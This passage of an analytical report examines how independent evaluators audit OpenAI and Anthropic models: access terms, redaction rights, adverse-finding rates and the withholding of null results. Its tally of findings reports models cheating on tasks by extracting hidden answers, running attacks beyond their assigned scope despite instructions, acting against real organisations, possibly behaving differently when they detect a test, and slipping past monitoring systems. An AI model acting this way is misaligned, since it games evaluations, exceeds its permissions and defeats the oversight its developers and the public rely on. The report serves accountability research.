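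OpenAI's engagements are narrower. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. Its staff will see selected tests, documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe, and many transcripts of earlier runs. They can also question a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning.

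METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers one training run, the company's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

Apollo will send six people for four months to test four claims about subversion, meaning covert action by a model against its developer's intentions:

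- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch story, Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, endanger security or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable.

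An agreed scope stops the developer from changing the subject once bad news appears, and it lets readers check whether the evaluator answered the questions it set out to answer. However, at least two of Apollo's four claims are broad negatives, which a limited search can refute but never prove. Suppose Apollo reads 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts of internal use and finds no attempt at subversion. The true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, with 95 percent confidence (the standard rule is 3/n when n random trials produce no events). If OpenAI's staff had used the models a million times in that period, there could have been about 300 attempts. The rule also assumes a random sample, and a sample from models and periods that the developer helped to choose isn't random.

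### Who approves the evaluator's staff

OpenAI must approve every Transluce employee who takes part in the pilot, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. None of the letter's five conditions covers this power. Some screening is reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models, but a developer could also use it to keep out a known critic, and outsiders would not find out unless the evaluator disclosed the rejection. Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI declined, but it has not promised to report which staff OpenAI rejected.

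Developers may want further controls. The Reuters report describes proposals to have the developer's employees observe embedded teams at work and to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second proposal would make leaks less likely, but it would also make evaluators more dependent on a single developer, which would raise V, the value of continued access in the earlier formula.

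### Who controls the text

A listed company can't withhold its auditor's opinion, but AI developers can control an evaluator's report in several ways. They may insist on approving the whole text or hold a contractual right to redact information. They can also declare a subject off limits before work begins.

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October 2026, weeks after both companies publicly endorsed evaluators' editorial independence. The companies feared that evaluators' staff would take proprietary information to rivals. One of the two people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently moved on by 8 October.

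Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. But it confirmed that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by firms new to it. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Even by these accounts, developers have considerable power over what is published. Reuters also saw a contract under which evaluators can't publish confidential information without the developer's consent, and nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns could be confidential.

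The two companies' published terms differ in how much they let the developer remove. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need its approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, has similar publication rights and employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in "narrow, predefined categories". The letter would allow redactions only for a fixed period and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

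Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". That phrase could cover much of the evidence. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

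Transluce also can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, so the public report will leave out even the most serious fault if it appears in one of them. The committee will receive the complete findings, so somebody outside OpenAI's management will know about the fault, but outsiders won't be able to tell from the public report whether anything was left out.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can also request the removal of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

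The attestation rule protects OpenAI from misunderstandings and gossip, since an employee may be wrong about someone else's project. But interviews are most useful for learning what nobody has written down, which is also the hardest information to verify independently. Employees may also be less frank if they know the company may have to confirm their remarks. The right to disclose refusals is therefore important, because outsiders could learn from a report how many attestations OpenAI declined.

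Developers can also influence a report without using formal power. METR and Redwood Research, the nonprofits that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said they removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information. But they acknowledged that their judgement calls when drafting, editing and redacting reflected a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. This is direct evidence that the prospect of future access affects what evaluators write, and readers know of it only because METR and Redwood disclosed it.

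### Describing the limits

The letter's signatories want evaluators to be open about their access and the broader terms of their work. METR and Redwood could not do this fully in their pilot study of OpenAI's monitoring system. Each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August 2026, and the researchers worked under escort on devices that OpenAI issued. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future.

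The later engagements are more open. METR can publicly judge whether Anthropic's redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. In an earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Opus 4.6, METR (2026) compared the original with the public version and assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope and Anthropic's stated reasons for them. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI declined, and will use AEF-1 to document its working conditions.

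Developers that take part in an evaluation sometimes limit what its report can disclose. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each participating developer, and the developers approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Such a report may be accurate throughout and still omit whatever the developers preferred to keep private.

The table compares the six engagements. A dash marks a point with no stated term.

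| Engagement | Payment | Access | Developer's control over the text | What the evaluator may disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo at OpenAI | – | Agreed claims, models and periods; employees authorised by OpenAI | Can request redactions of confidential information; must attest to employees' remarks that Apollo can't confirm | Effect of redactions; refused attestations |
| Transluce at OpenAI | None; OpenAI covers computing | A handful of models; selected tests and transcripts | Can request redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Access requested and declined; whether redactions affected its conclusions |
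| METR at OpenAI | None | One large training run | Redacts confidential information | Whether OpenAI made major redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | Model internals during training | Redacts confidential information | Whether OpenAI made major redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | None; METR uses its own funds | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | No veto; narrow redactions | Whether redactions were justified |
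| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic pays directly | Comparable to an employee's in principle; details unsettled in September | Approval rights over reports by new evaluators, probably including Accenture | – |

The entries on OpenAI's redactions for METR and Goodfire reflect the company's general practice, which may differ from their individual contracts.

### The dispute over "employee-like" access

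In September, Altman promised "employee-like access". Critics told NPR, the American public radio network, that OpenAI had fallen far short, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow and only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

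OpenAI had recently dismissed Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, along with two other safety employees. He argued that embedded auditing can achieve its aims only if auditors get real employee-level access, rather than being hired for a specific job. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly.

OpenAI replied that there were no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI's assessors can ask to speak to employees who have not been approved in advance and can request statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

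The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce itself writes that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI's point about standards is fair in that the industry has not settled on any, as Anthropic also observed in September. But the open letter set out detailed conditions two months before OpenAI's announcement.

Whether the narrower access is enough depends on the claim being tested. Transluce can probably judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests from the tests, their transcripts and the models. An evaluator who wanted to know whether managers had ignored a warning would need to read messages and talk privately with staff. Von Arx argues for interviews because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. An evaluator limited to agreed documents and approved employees may never learn what else it should have asked about.

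OpenAI and Anthropic have each met different parts of the letter's requests. The signatories want several evaluators with expertise in different risks, and OpenAI has four. They also want evaluators to have the same access as privileged employees. Anthropic has given METR nearly that much access, but has not yet done so for its other evaluators.

### Which terms distinguish evaluators

Some terms are so common that they barely help to tell evaluators apart. Every developer keeps some right to remove confidential information, and evaluators routinely claim control over their conclusions. Even METR, which does not depend on developers' money, accepts computing resources from them. Marking an evaluator down for any of these terms would mean marking down nearly all of them.

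The following differences are more informative:

- whether the developer can block a whole report or only remove parts of it
- whether the contract lists the categories of information that the developer can remove
- whether the evaluator may publicly contest a redaction or a refusal
- whether the contract puts certain models or subjects off limits
- whether the evaluator sells other services to the developer or helps to sell its products

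Most of these differences depend on the engagement as much as on the evaluator. Between August and October, METR went from terms that barred it from independently disclosing OpenAI's redactions to terms that let it publicly criticise Anthropic's. The later contract was better, probably helped by public pressure after the Hugging Face attack and by METR's earlier work with Anthropic, but METR itself had not become more independent. Outsiders should therefore consider these terms report by report and not use them to rank organisations.

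The worst terms an evaluator will accept reveal more about the evaluator. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the September letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce agreed to a pilot without the access demanded in the letter. It openly described the pilot as a first step towards broader access in 2027, and outsiders will learn more from whether it accepts the same restrictions again. METR's standing policy is to refuse compensation for every risk assessment, so the refusal is evidence about the organisation as a whole.

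### Ways to game the terms

A developer and an evaluator could meet a demand for transparency with boilerplate. For example, the evaluator might end every report by stating that the developer reviewed the text and that no redactions affected the conclusions. Even if that were true each time, it would not help readers judge whether the evaluator is independent, because an evaluator controlled by the developer could write the same thing.

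Specific details are harder to fake. In a 2025 online comment, METR employee Sato listed what METR had redacted from its public report on OpenAI's GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background to an interim report. He added that the redactions had not changed the report's conclusions or tone. Readers had to trust him on that, but they could judge whether such omissions were likely to matter. A useful disclosure would give the number of redactions, the category of each, and every request the developer refused.

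Free computing is another way around the rules, since an evaluator that refuses cash can still depend on the developer. Suppose an evaluator spends $600,000 on salaries for an engagement, and the developer provides free computing with a list price of $900,000. The evaluator can truthfully report that it received no payment, yet the developer has covered 60 percent of the $1.5 million cost. The letter would forbid this only if the free computing were conditional on the findings.

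The permitted uses of the computing also matter. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing for one pilot, so withdrawing it would affect only that pilot. METR uses the tokens it gets from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a developer that stopped supplying them could disrupt METR's other work. AVERI, an auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but accepts model credits from six companies, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Taking credits from several developers makes AVERI less dependent on any one of them. An evaluator could make its dependence easier to judge by publishing the list price of the computing it receives and that computing's share of its total costs.

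Commercial ties outside the engagement are the hardest to see. An evaluator could charge nothing for a safety review and earn its money from a separate consulting contract, much as an audit firm might accept a low audit fee to win tax work. Developers can also fund the tests themselves, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. A statement that covers only the engagement would leave out such payments. Outsiders need to know the total value of business between the two organisations, including their parent companies, since Faculty's accounts would not include what its parent, Accenture, earns by selling Claude.

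Finally, a developer can reward an evaluator with a better contract. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication rights after SecureBio reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Transluce expects broader access after its pilot, but the details are not final. Starting with limited access is a sensible way to build trust, and neither developer has tied the next step to favourable findings. But the evaluator writes its first report while its next contract is undecided, like Andy in Bak-Coleman's parable. Developers could remove much of this pressure by fixing the terms of the next engagement before the first one begins.

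## How often an evaluator reports adverse findings

The terms of an engagement limit what an evaluator can publish. Outsiders can also look at what it did publish, much as accounting researchers ask how often an auditor warns that a distressed client may fail. For AI evaluators the equivalent measure is the adverse-finding rate:

adverse-finding rate = engagements that led to an adverse finding ÷ all engagements

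An evaluator that completed 20 engagements and published an adverse finding in 5 of them has an adverse-finding rate of 25 percent. A rate close to zero may mean that the evaluator favors developers, or that the models it tested were safe.

Auditors' going-concern warnings are easy to count. AI evaluators describe their results in their own words, so two honest researchers could disagree about whether the same report was adverse. The rate of adverse findings therefore needs a stricter definition in AI evaluation than in accounting.

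### Findings and engagements

Under a workable rule, a finding is adverse if the evaluator concludes, about a named developer or model, that:

- the model has reached a danger threshold, and the developer had not already said so
- people or models can get past a safeguard or monitoring system
- the model acts against its instructions in ways that could hurt people outside the test
- the evidence does not support one of the developer's safety claims

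The conclusion has to appear in the report's summary, where ordinary readers will see it.

An engagement counts as adverse at most once, however many faults the evaluator lists. For example, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that UK AISI documented 19 actions that models took to try to compromise real people and organisations during its cyber tests in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Counting every action would give the institute 19 adverse findings, although its researchers tied them all to "a few connected behaviors". Counting engagements gives two, one for each developer.

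The denominator can be wrong in a similar way. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the institute's technical paper, which puts the 19 actions in the context of 122 evaluation attempts. Dividing 19 by 122 gives 16 percent, but that is how often agents misbehaved in two cyber challenges, not how often the institute criticises developers.

Some evaluations are done without any agreement with the developer. METR lists eleven reports on models since January 2025, and marks eight as partnerships and three, all on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, as having no company involvement. Those three belong in a separate count from engagements, since METR had no privileged access to lose by being harsh. Engagements that never led to a public report belong in the denominator of the adverse-finding rate, but outsiders can rarely count them.

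### Hard cases

An evaluator may report that a risk is low but rising. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Two months earlier, Anthropic maintained in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) remained low. An evaluator could consistently believe both. The rule treats "low but rising" as adverse only if the evaluator puts the risk higher than the developer does, or says that the evidence no longer supports the word "low". Otherwise a captive evaluator could add "but rising" to every report and have a high rate of adverse findings without contradicting anybody.

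Sometimes a developer announces a danger before an evaluator reports it. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's own safety framework, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). In December UK AISI published results of a test in which models had to take control of a hardened simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on cybersecurity, called this a significant step up.

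The public learned something important from that test. But OpenAI had little reason to mind, because it had said much the same three months earlier and could cite the result as proof of its model's power. The institute lost no goodwill by publishing the result, so publication is weak evidence that it will publish what a developer dislikes. The rule does not count the result as adverse.

A third difficulty arises when the developer fixes a flaw before release, for example by repairing a safeguard after an evaluator got an early version of the model to give dangerous instructions. The developer could fairly say that the released model is sound, but leaving such cases out would penalise evaluators for some of their most useful work. It is better to count the finding as adverse if the evaluator published it, and to record separately that the developer fixed the flaw. If the evaluator told only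 the developer, there is no published finding to count.

The two security holes that CAISI, the American centre, found in ChatGPT Agent come close to this case, though CAISI attacked the released product. The episode is good evidence of CAISI's skill, because its team found a way to exploit holes it had first thought useless to attackers. But OpenAI willingly publicised the story itself, so the episode is poor evidence that CAISI is willing to offend developers.

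The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that METR (2026) published in June is harder to classify than any of these. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. But METR also judged that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, reasoning that a company able to catch these faults would probably catch worse ones. Whether the report counts as adverse therefore depends on whether one counts bad behaviour or verdicts on risk.

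OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### A small tally

The table applies the rule to ten engagements from 2026. "Borderline" marks reports that mix good and bad news. It also marks reports of strong hacking ability without a finding on whether the model crossed a threshold, since developers may welcome a high ability score as much as they fear it. The main findings come from the evaluators' own summaries, including METR's and UK AISI's lists of posts, unless another source is cited.

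| Evaluator | Published | Subject | Main finding | Adverse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | March | Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents | Several new vulnerabilities | Yes |
| METR | June | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Record cheating rate, but below the Critical threshold | Borderline |
| METR | September | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | Consistent with Anthropic's view that AI had not doubled its pace of development | No |
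| METR, with Redwood | October | OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents | A number of new vulnerabilities | Yes |
| UK AISI | Spring | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Significant improvement in simulated multi-step cyberattacks | Borderline |
| UK AISI | Spring | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Among the strongest models tested on cyber tasks | Borderline |
| UK AISI | August | Anthropic's Mythos 5 | Unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations | Yes |
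| UK AISI | August | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | The same behaviour, in fewer cases | Yes |
| UK AISI | September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | More unsanctioned attacks in simulations than earlier models | Yes |
| UK AISI | December | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Took over a hardened simulated network | No |

METR reported clearly adverse findings in 2 of 4 engagements and UK AISI in 3 of 6, so both have a rate of 50 percent. If the borderline cases count as adverse, METR's rate rises to 75 percent and UK AISI's to 83 percent. Across all ten engagements, counting the three borderline reports as adverse raises the rate from 50 to 80 percent.

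The September result on Astra is the clearest adverse finding in the table. In simulations, the model attacked software outside the scope of its security task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed attacks in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra still completed some attacks after the institute reworded the instructions to clarify the scope. The institute had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity. It cautioned that the model might have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, but thought it possible that the model could attempt such attacks outside one.

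That finding concerns conduct by the model that few developers would advertise, and the institute needs OpenAI's consent to test models before release, so publishing it is evidence of candour. The August findings are less straightforward evidence because they also reflect on the institute, whose agents were acting on the live internet during a test. UK AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new", and has since tightened the security of its evaluations.

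The row on Claude Opus 5.5 relies partly on Anthropic's own reporting. METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks to help judge whether AI was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic (METR, 2026). Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. Anthropic then reported that external testing, which presumably includes METR's work, was consistent with its own view.

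The table has no rows for Apollo Research. Apollo's engagement at OpenAI is too recent to count, and a full tally would have to classify its earlier work by the same rule. The table also omits everything from 2025, including METR's reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It leaves out METR's five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports because they mainly test whether METR agrees with the company.

METR also tests more models than it writes full reports about. In its progress report for June to August 2025, METR (2025) mentions evaluations of Claude 4 Opus and Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Grok 4, none of which appears in its list of model reports. METR may have run some of those tests without an agreement with the developer.

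Another omission is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which outsiders would struggle to classify. The evaluators could share their highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. They add that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Some adverse findings are not tied to a single engagement. The British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that every system the institute had tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass. A criticism of all developers at once is unlikely to make any of them withdraw the institute's access, so it deserves less credit than the same criticism of one developer.

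### Why the raw rate misleads

How often an evaluator reports adverse findings depends partly on which models it tests and when. METR's eight partnership reports since January 2025 all cover models from Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator that worked with less careful developers would probably find more faults even if it were no more candid. An evaluator that ran the December network test only on GPT-5.6 Sol would have had nothing alarming to report, but it would have had a great deal if it had tested Astra.

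Evaluators also look for different risks, and some kinds of test nearly always end in an adverse finding. When a developer asks an outsider to break a monitoring system, the outsider usually succeeds. Both of METR's clear adverse findings in the table came from this sort of work, and neither of its two model evaluations produced one. An evaluator that specialised in attacking safeguards could report adverse findings nearly 100 percent of the time without displeasing a client, because its clients ask it to find weaknesses.

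Thresholds and test conditions differ too. METR compared GPT-5.6 Sol with a threshold from OpenAI's framework, but its work on Claude Opus 5.5 was not meant to check compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so it could not have reported a breach of one. UK AISI tested Astra without the filters that OpenAI normally applies. This is a sensible way to learn what the model tends to do, but the result can't fairly be compared with another evaluator's test of the model with its filters on.

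### The same model and the same question

Researchers can remove most of these differences by comparing two evaluators that tested the same model for the same risk, with the same threshold and under the same conditions. If one reports adverse findings much more often, the difference must come from the evaluators themselves.

Few such pairs exist yet. METR and UK AISI have both tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR studied whether it could automate AI research, while UK AISI studied its hacking. The two government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published a single assessment, so there are no separate verdicts to compare. The four organisations that OpenAI engaged in November have different assignments, so they cover more risks but give outsiders no second opinion on any of them.

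Comparing two evaluators' findings on the same model can mislead if they tested different things. OpenAI reports that, across its alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. UK AISI found the opposite for one kind of attack in one set of simulations. Both can be right, since a model may improve on average and get worse in a particular situation.

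Outsiders can more easily check whether one evaluator treats developers the same way. UK AISI gives many models the same cyber tasks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of the expert-level tasks on average, ahead of Claude Mythos Preview at 68.6 percent, GPT-5.4 at 52.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 at 48.6 percent. If the institute called 71 percent from one company reassuring and 69 percent from another alarming, readers could see the bias.

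To compare evaluators properly, a government or a group of funders would need to commission two of them for the same job. Both evaluators would need equal access, or the better-informed one would find more faults. They would also have to work without seeing each other's conclusions, because an evaluator that knows its rival found nothing may soften its own report.

### How many engagements a comparison needs

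Suppose one evaluator has reported adverse findings in 2 of 10 engagements and another in 5 of 10. These 20 engagements are too few to show reliably that the second evaluator is more candid. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would divide the 7 engagements with adverse findings at least this unevenly between two equally candid evaluators. There are 184,756 ways to choose which 10 of the 20 engagements belong to the first evaluator, and 64,636 of them give a split at least as uneven as 2 against 5. The probability (p) is therefore about 0.35, while researchers usually want p below 0.05 before they call a difference reliable.

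Samples this small can reveal only a very large difference between rates. For example, comparing 1 in 10 with 7 in 10 gives a p-value of 0.02.

To plan a comparison, a researcher can estimate how many engagements each evaluator needs (n) from the two true rates, p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 20 and 40 percent:

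n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24) ÷ 0.04 ≈ 78

So each evaluator needs about 80 engagements, or roughly 90 if the researcher uses Fisher's more conservative test. METR has published eight partnership reports in about 20 months. At that pace, reaching 80 would take about 16 years. Including its reviews of risk reports and its tests of monitoring systems would roughly halve the wait, but would mix kinds of work with very different rates of adverse findings. Either way, the models and probably the evaluator's staff would have changed completely by then.

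Pairing evaluators on the same models makes better use of small numbers. Imagine that evaluators A and B each test the same 20 models for the same risk:

| | B reports an adverse finding | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A reports an adverse finding | 4 | 6 |
| A does not | 0 | 10 |

A reports adverse findings in 50 percent of its engagements and B in 20 percent. If they had tested different models, Fisher's test would give a p of about 0.10, which is too weak to rely on. Because they tested the same models, a researcher can look only at the six on which they disagreed, and in all six A reported adverse findings and B did not. If the two were equally strict, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all six going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. It can show that A is stricter than B with a quarter of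 the engagements, but not whether A is exaggerating or B is holding back.

### How evaluators could game the rate

If funders or journalists ranked evaluators by this rate, evaluators would have a reason to raise it, most easily by reporting many trivial findings. An evaluator that finds a confusing error message in every safeguard it tests could call each message a failure and reach 100 percent.

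Counting each engagement once helps a little, and weighting findings by severity helps more. Suppose a minor finding scores 1, a serious one 3 and a critical one 10. Over ten engagements, evaluator A reports eight minor findings, and evaluator B reports one minor and two critical ones. A's raw rate is 80 percent and B's is 30 percent, but A scores 0.8 points per engagement and B scores 2.1.

The weights are a matter of judgement. If a critical finding scored 2 instead of 10, B's score would fall to 0.5 and A would lead again. Whoever compiles the scores should therefore fix the weights in advance and have people who don't know the evaluator's name grade each finding. They could also publish the share of engagements with a critical finding, which needs no weights and is 0 percent for A and 20 percent for B. Neither measure works well where developers have redacted the evidence graders need.

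An evaluator could also be harsh on small developers and mild on large ones. For example, it might report adverse findings in one of ten engagements with large companies and seven of ten with small ones. Its overall rate would be a respectable 40 percent, yet it would rarely have criticised the companies whose access it most needs. Outsiders can check for this by calculating the rate separately for each developer, or at least for developers that give the evaluator valuable access and those that do not. A gap between the two rates is a reason to look closer but not proof of bias, because small companies may really have weaker safeguards. A second evaluator's verdicts on the same models would help settle the question.

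Thresholds are easier to manipulate, because few readers will check how an evaluator chose them. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much can depend on scoring. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Its estimate for Sol was about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded the tasks on which Sol cheated, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. An evaluator with an alarm threshold of 50 hours could determine whether such a model crossed it by choosing how to score the cheating after seeing the results.

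METR published all three estimates and said that none was a robust measurement, which is a good defence against suspicion. An evaluator is better protected if it fixes the threshold, scoring rules and test conditions before testing starts and lodges a dated copy with a third party. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that it aimed eventually to define in advance which results it would consider above a threshold. Evaluators should still be free to report dangers nobody foresaw, as long as they label those findings as unplanned.

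Evaluators can also manipulate the denominator. An evaluator with three adverse engagements and five clean ones could publish a separate report on each adverse engagement and one joint report on the clean ones. Anyone who counted reports would then calculate an adverse rate of 3 in 4 instead of 3 in 8. An evaluator that wanted to look agreeable to developers could do the reverse. Counting agreements with developers instead of reports prevents both, but only if evaluators disclose what work they agreed to do. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit reports follow a standard structure covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. If every report also gave the date and subject of the agreement behind it, outsiders could count the published engagements regardless of how the evaluator grouped them into reports.

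## Publishing unwelcome and null results

Counting agreements instead of reports would also expose engagements that never led to a report. An evaluator can favour developers without softening any report, by publishing the results that suit them and withholding the others.

### Two kinds of negative result

"Negative result" can mean an adverse finding, which is bad news for the developer, or a null result, which is a finding of no effect or no dangerous capability. In drug research a null result is usually also adverse, because a company doesn't want to learn that its new drug works no better than a placebo. In tests for dangerous capabilities a null result is usually good news for the developer, which is glad to learn that its model gives no help to someone planning a poisoning. But a finding that a new safeguard makes no difference is both null and adverse.

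Developers and evaluators can each have reasons to bury either kind:

| Result | Why the developer might want it withheld | Why the evaluator might withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse finding | It contradicts a safety claim or could delay a release | The developer may not invite the evaluator back |
| Null result on a danger | It undercuts claims about how powerful the model is | It weakens the case for funding the evaluator, or suggests that its testers got too little out of the model |
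| Null result on a safeguard | The safeguard doesn't do what the developer promised | The developer may not invite the evaluator back |

An evaluator that serves developers would publish tests that found no danger and withhold alarming results. An evaluator that raises money by warning about AI would be tempted to do the reverse, and would look independent to anyone who counted only its adverse findings.

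Withholding null results can mislead the public even if every published report is honest. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) explains that the psychologist Robert Rosenthal called this the "file drawer problem" in 1979. In his worst case, journals publish only the 5 percent of studies that find an effect by chance, while the other 95 percent sit in researchers' drawers. Suppose 20 evaluators independently test a harmless model for the same danger, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. If only those that raise one publish, the public will hear of a danger that doesn't exist.

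### What silence can mean

A report may be missing because nobody tested the model, or because an evaluator tested it but lacked the right to publish, chose not to publish, or is still writing the report.

Suppose developers release 100 models in a year and evaluators test 40. Ten of the 40 contracts forbid publication. Evaluators are free to publish on the other 30 but do so for only 24.

| What outsiders can see | Models without a report | Reports withheld by choice |
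|---|---|---|
| Published reports only | 76 | 6 (8%) |
| Also which models evaluators tested | 16 | 6 (38%) |
| Also which contracts allowed publication | 6 | 6 (100%) |

If outsiders saw only the reports and took silence for a cover-up, they would be wrong 92 percent of the time. To interpret the silence, they also need to know who tested what, and on what terms.

Some people took METR for an auditor after its first tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and METR had to explain that it had not audited either model or provided meaningful oversight. The tests were informal pilots under confidentiality agreements. METR never had the final version of GPT-4 and could not train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Nobody formally expected its results to affect the decision to release. METR also had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it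 found, so outsiders could not infer from its silence that it had found no serious problem.

METR now discloses limits on its freedom to publish at the top of some reports. Its evaluations of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol both open with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. An evaluator that publishes no report can't disclose limits this way. In 2025 OpenAI released excerpts from its contracts with outside testers, which require testers to get written approval before publishing and to keep the outputs of unreleased models confidential. One excerpt also makes the terms of the agreement confidential. A tester bound by that clause might not be free to explain why it didn't publish, although OpenAI has eased this problem by releasing the excerpts.

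A legal duty to publish doesn't help much if the parties can decide whether it applies to them. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission and publish independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), employers have complete discretion to decide whether the law covers them, and only nineteen audits appeared in the law's first six months. Outsiders can't tell how many employers should have published one.

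### A register of engagements

A better indicator is the share of an evaluator's engagements that end in a public report:

publication share = engagements that ended in a public report ÷ engagements started

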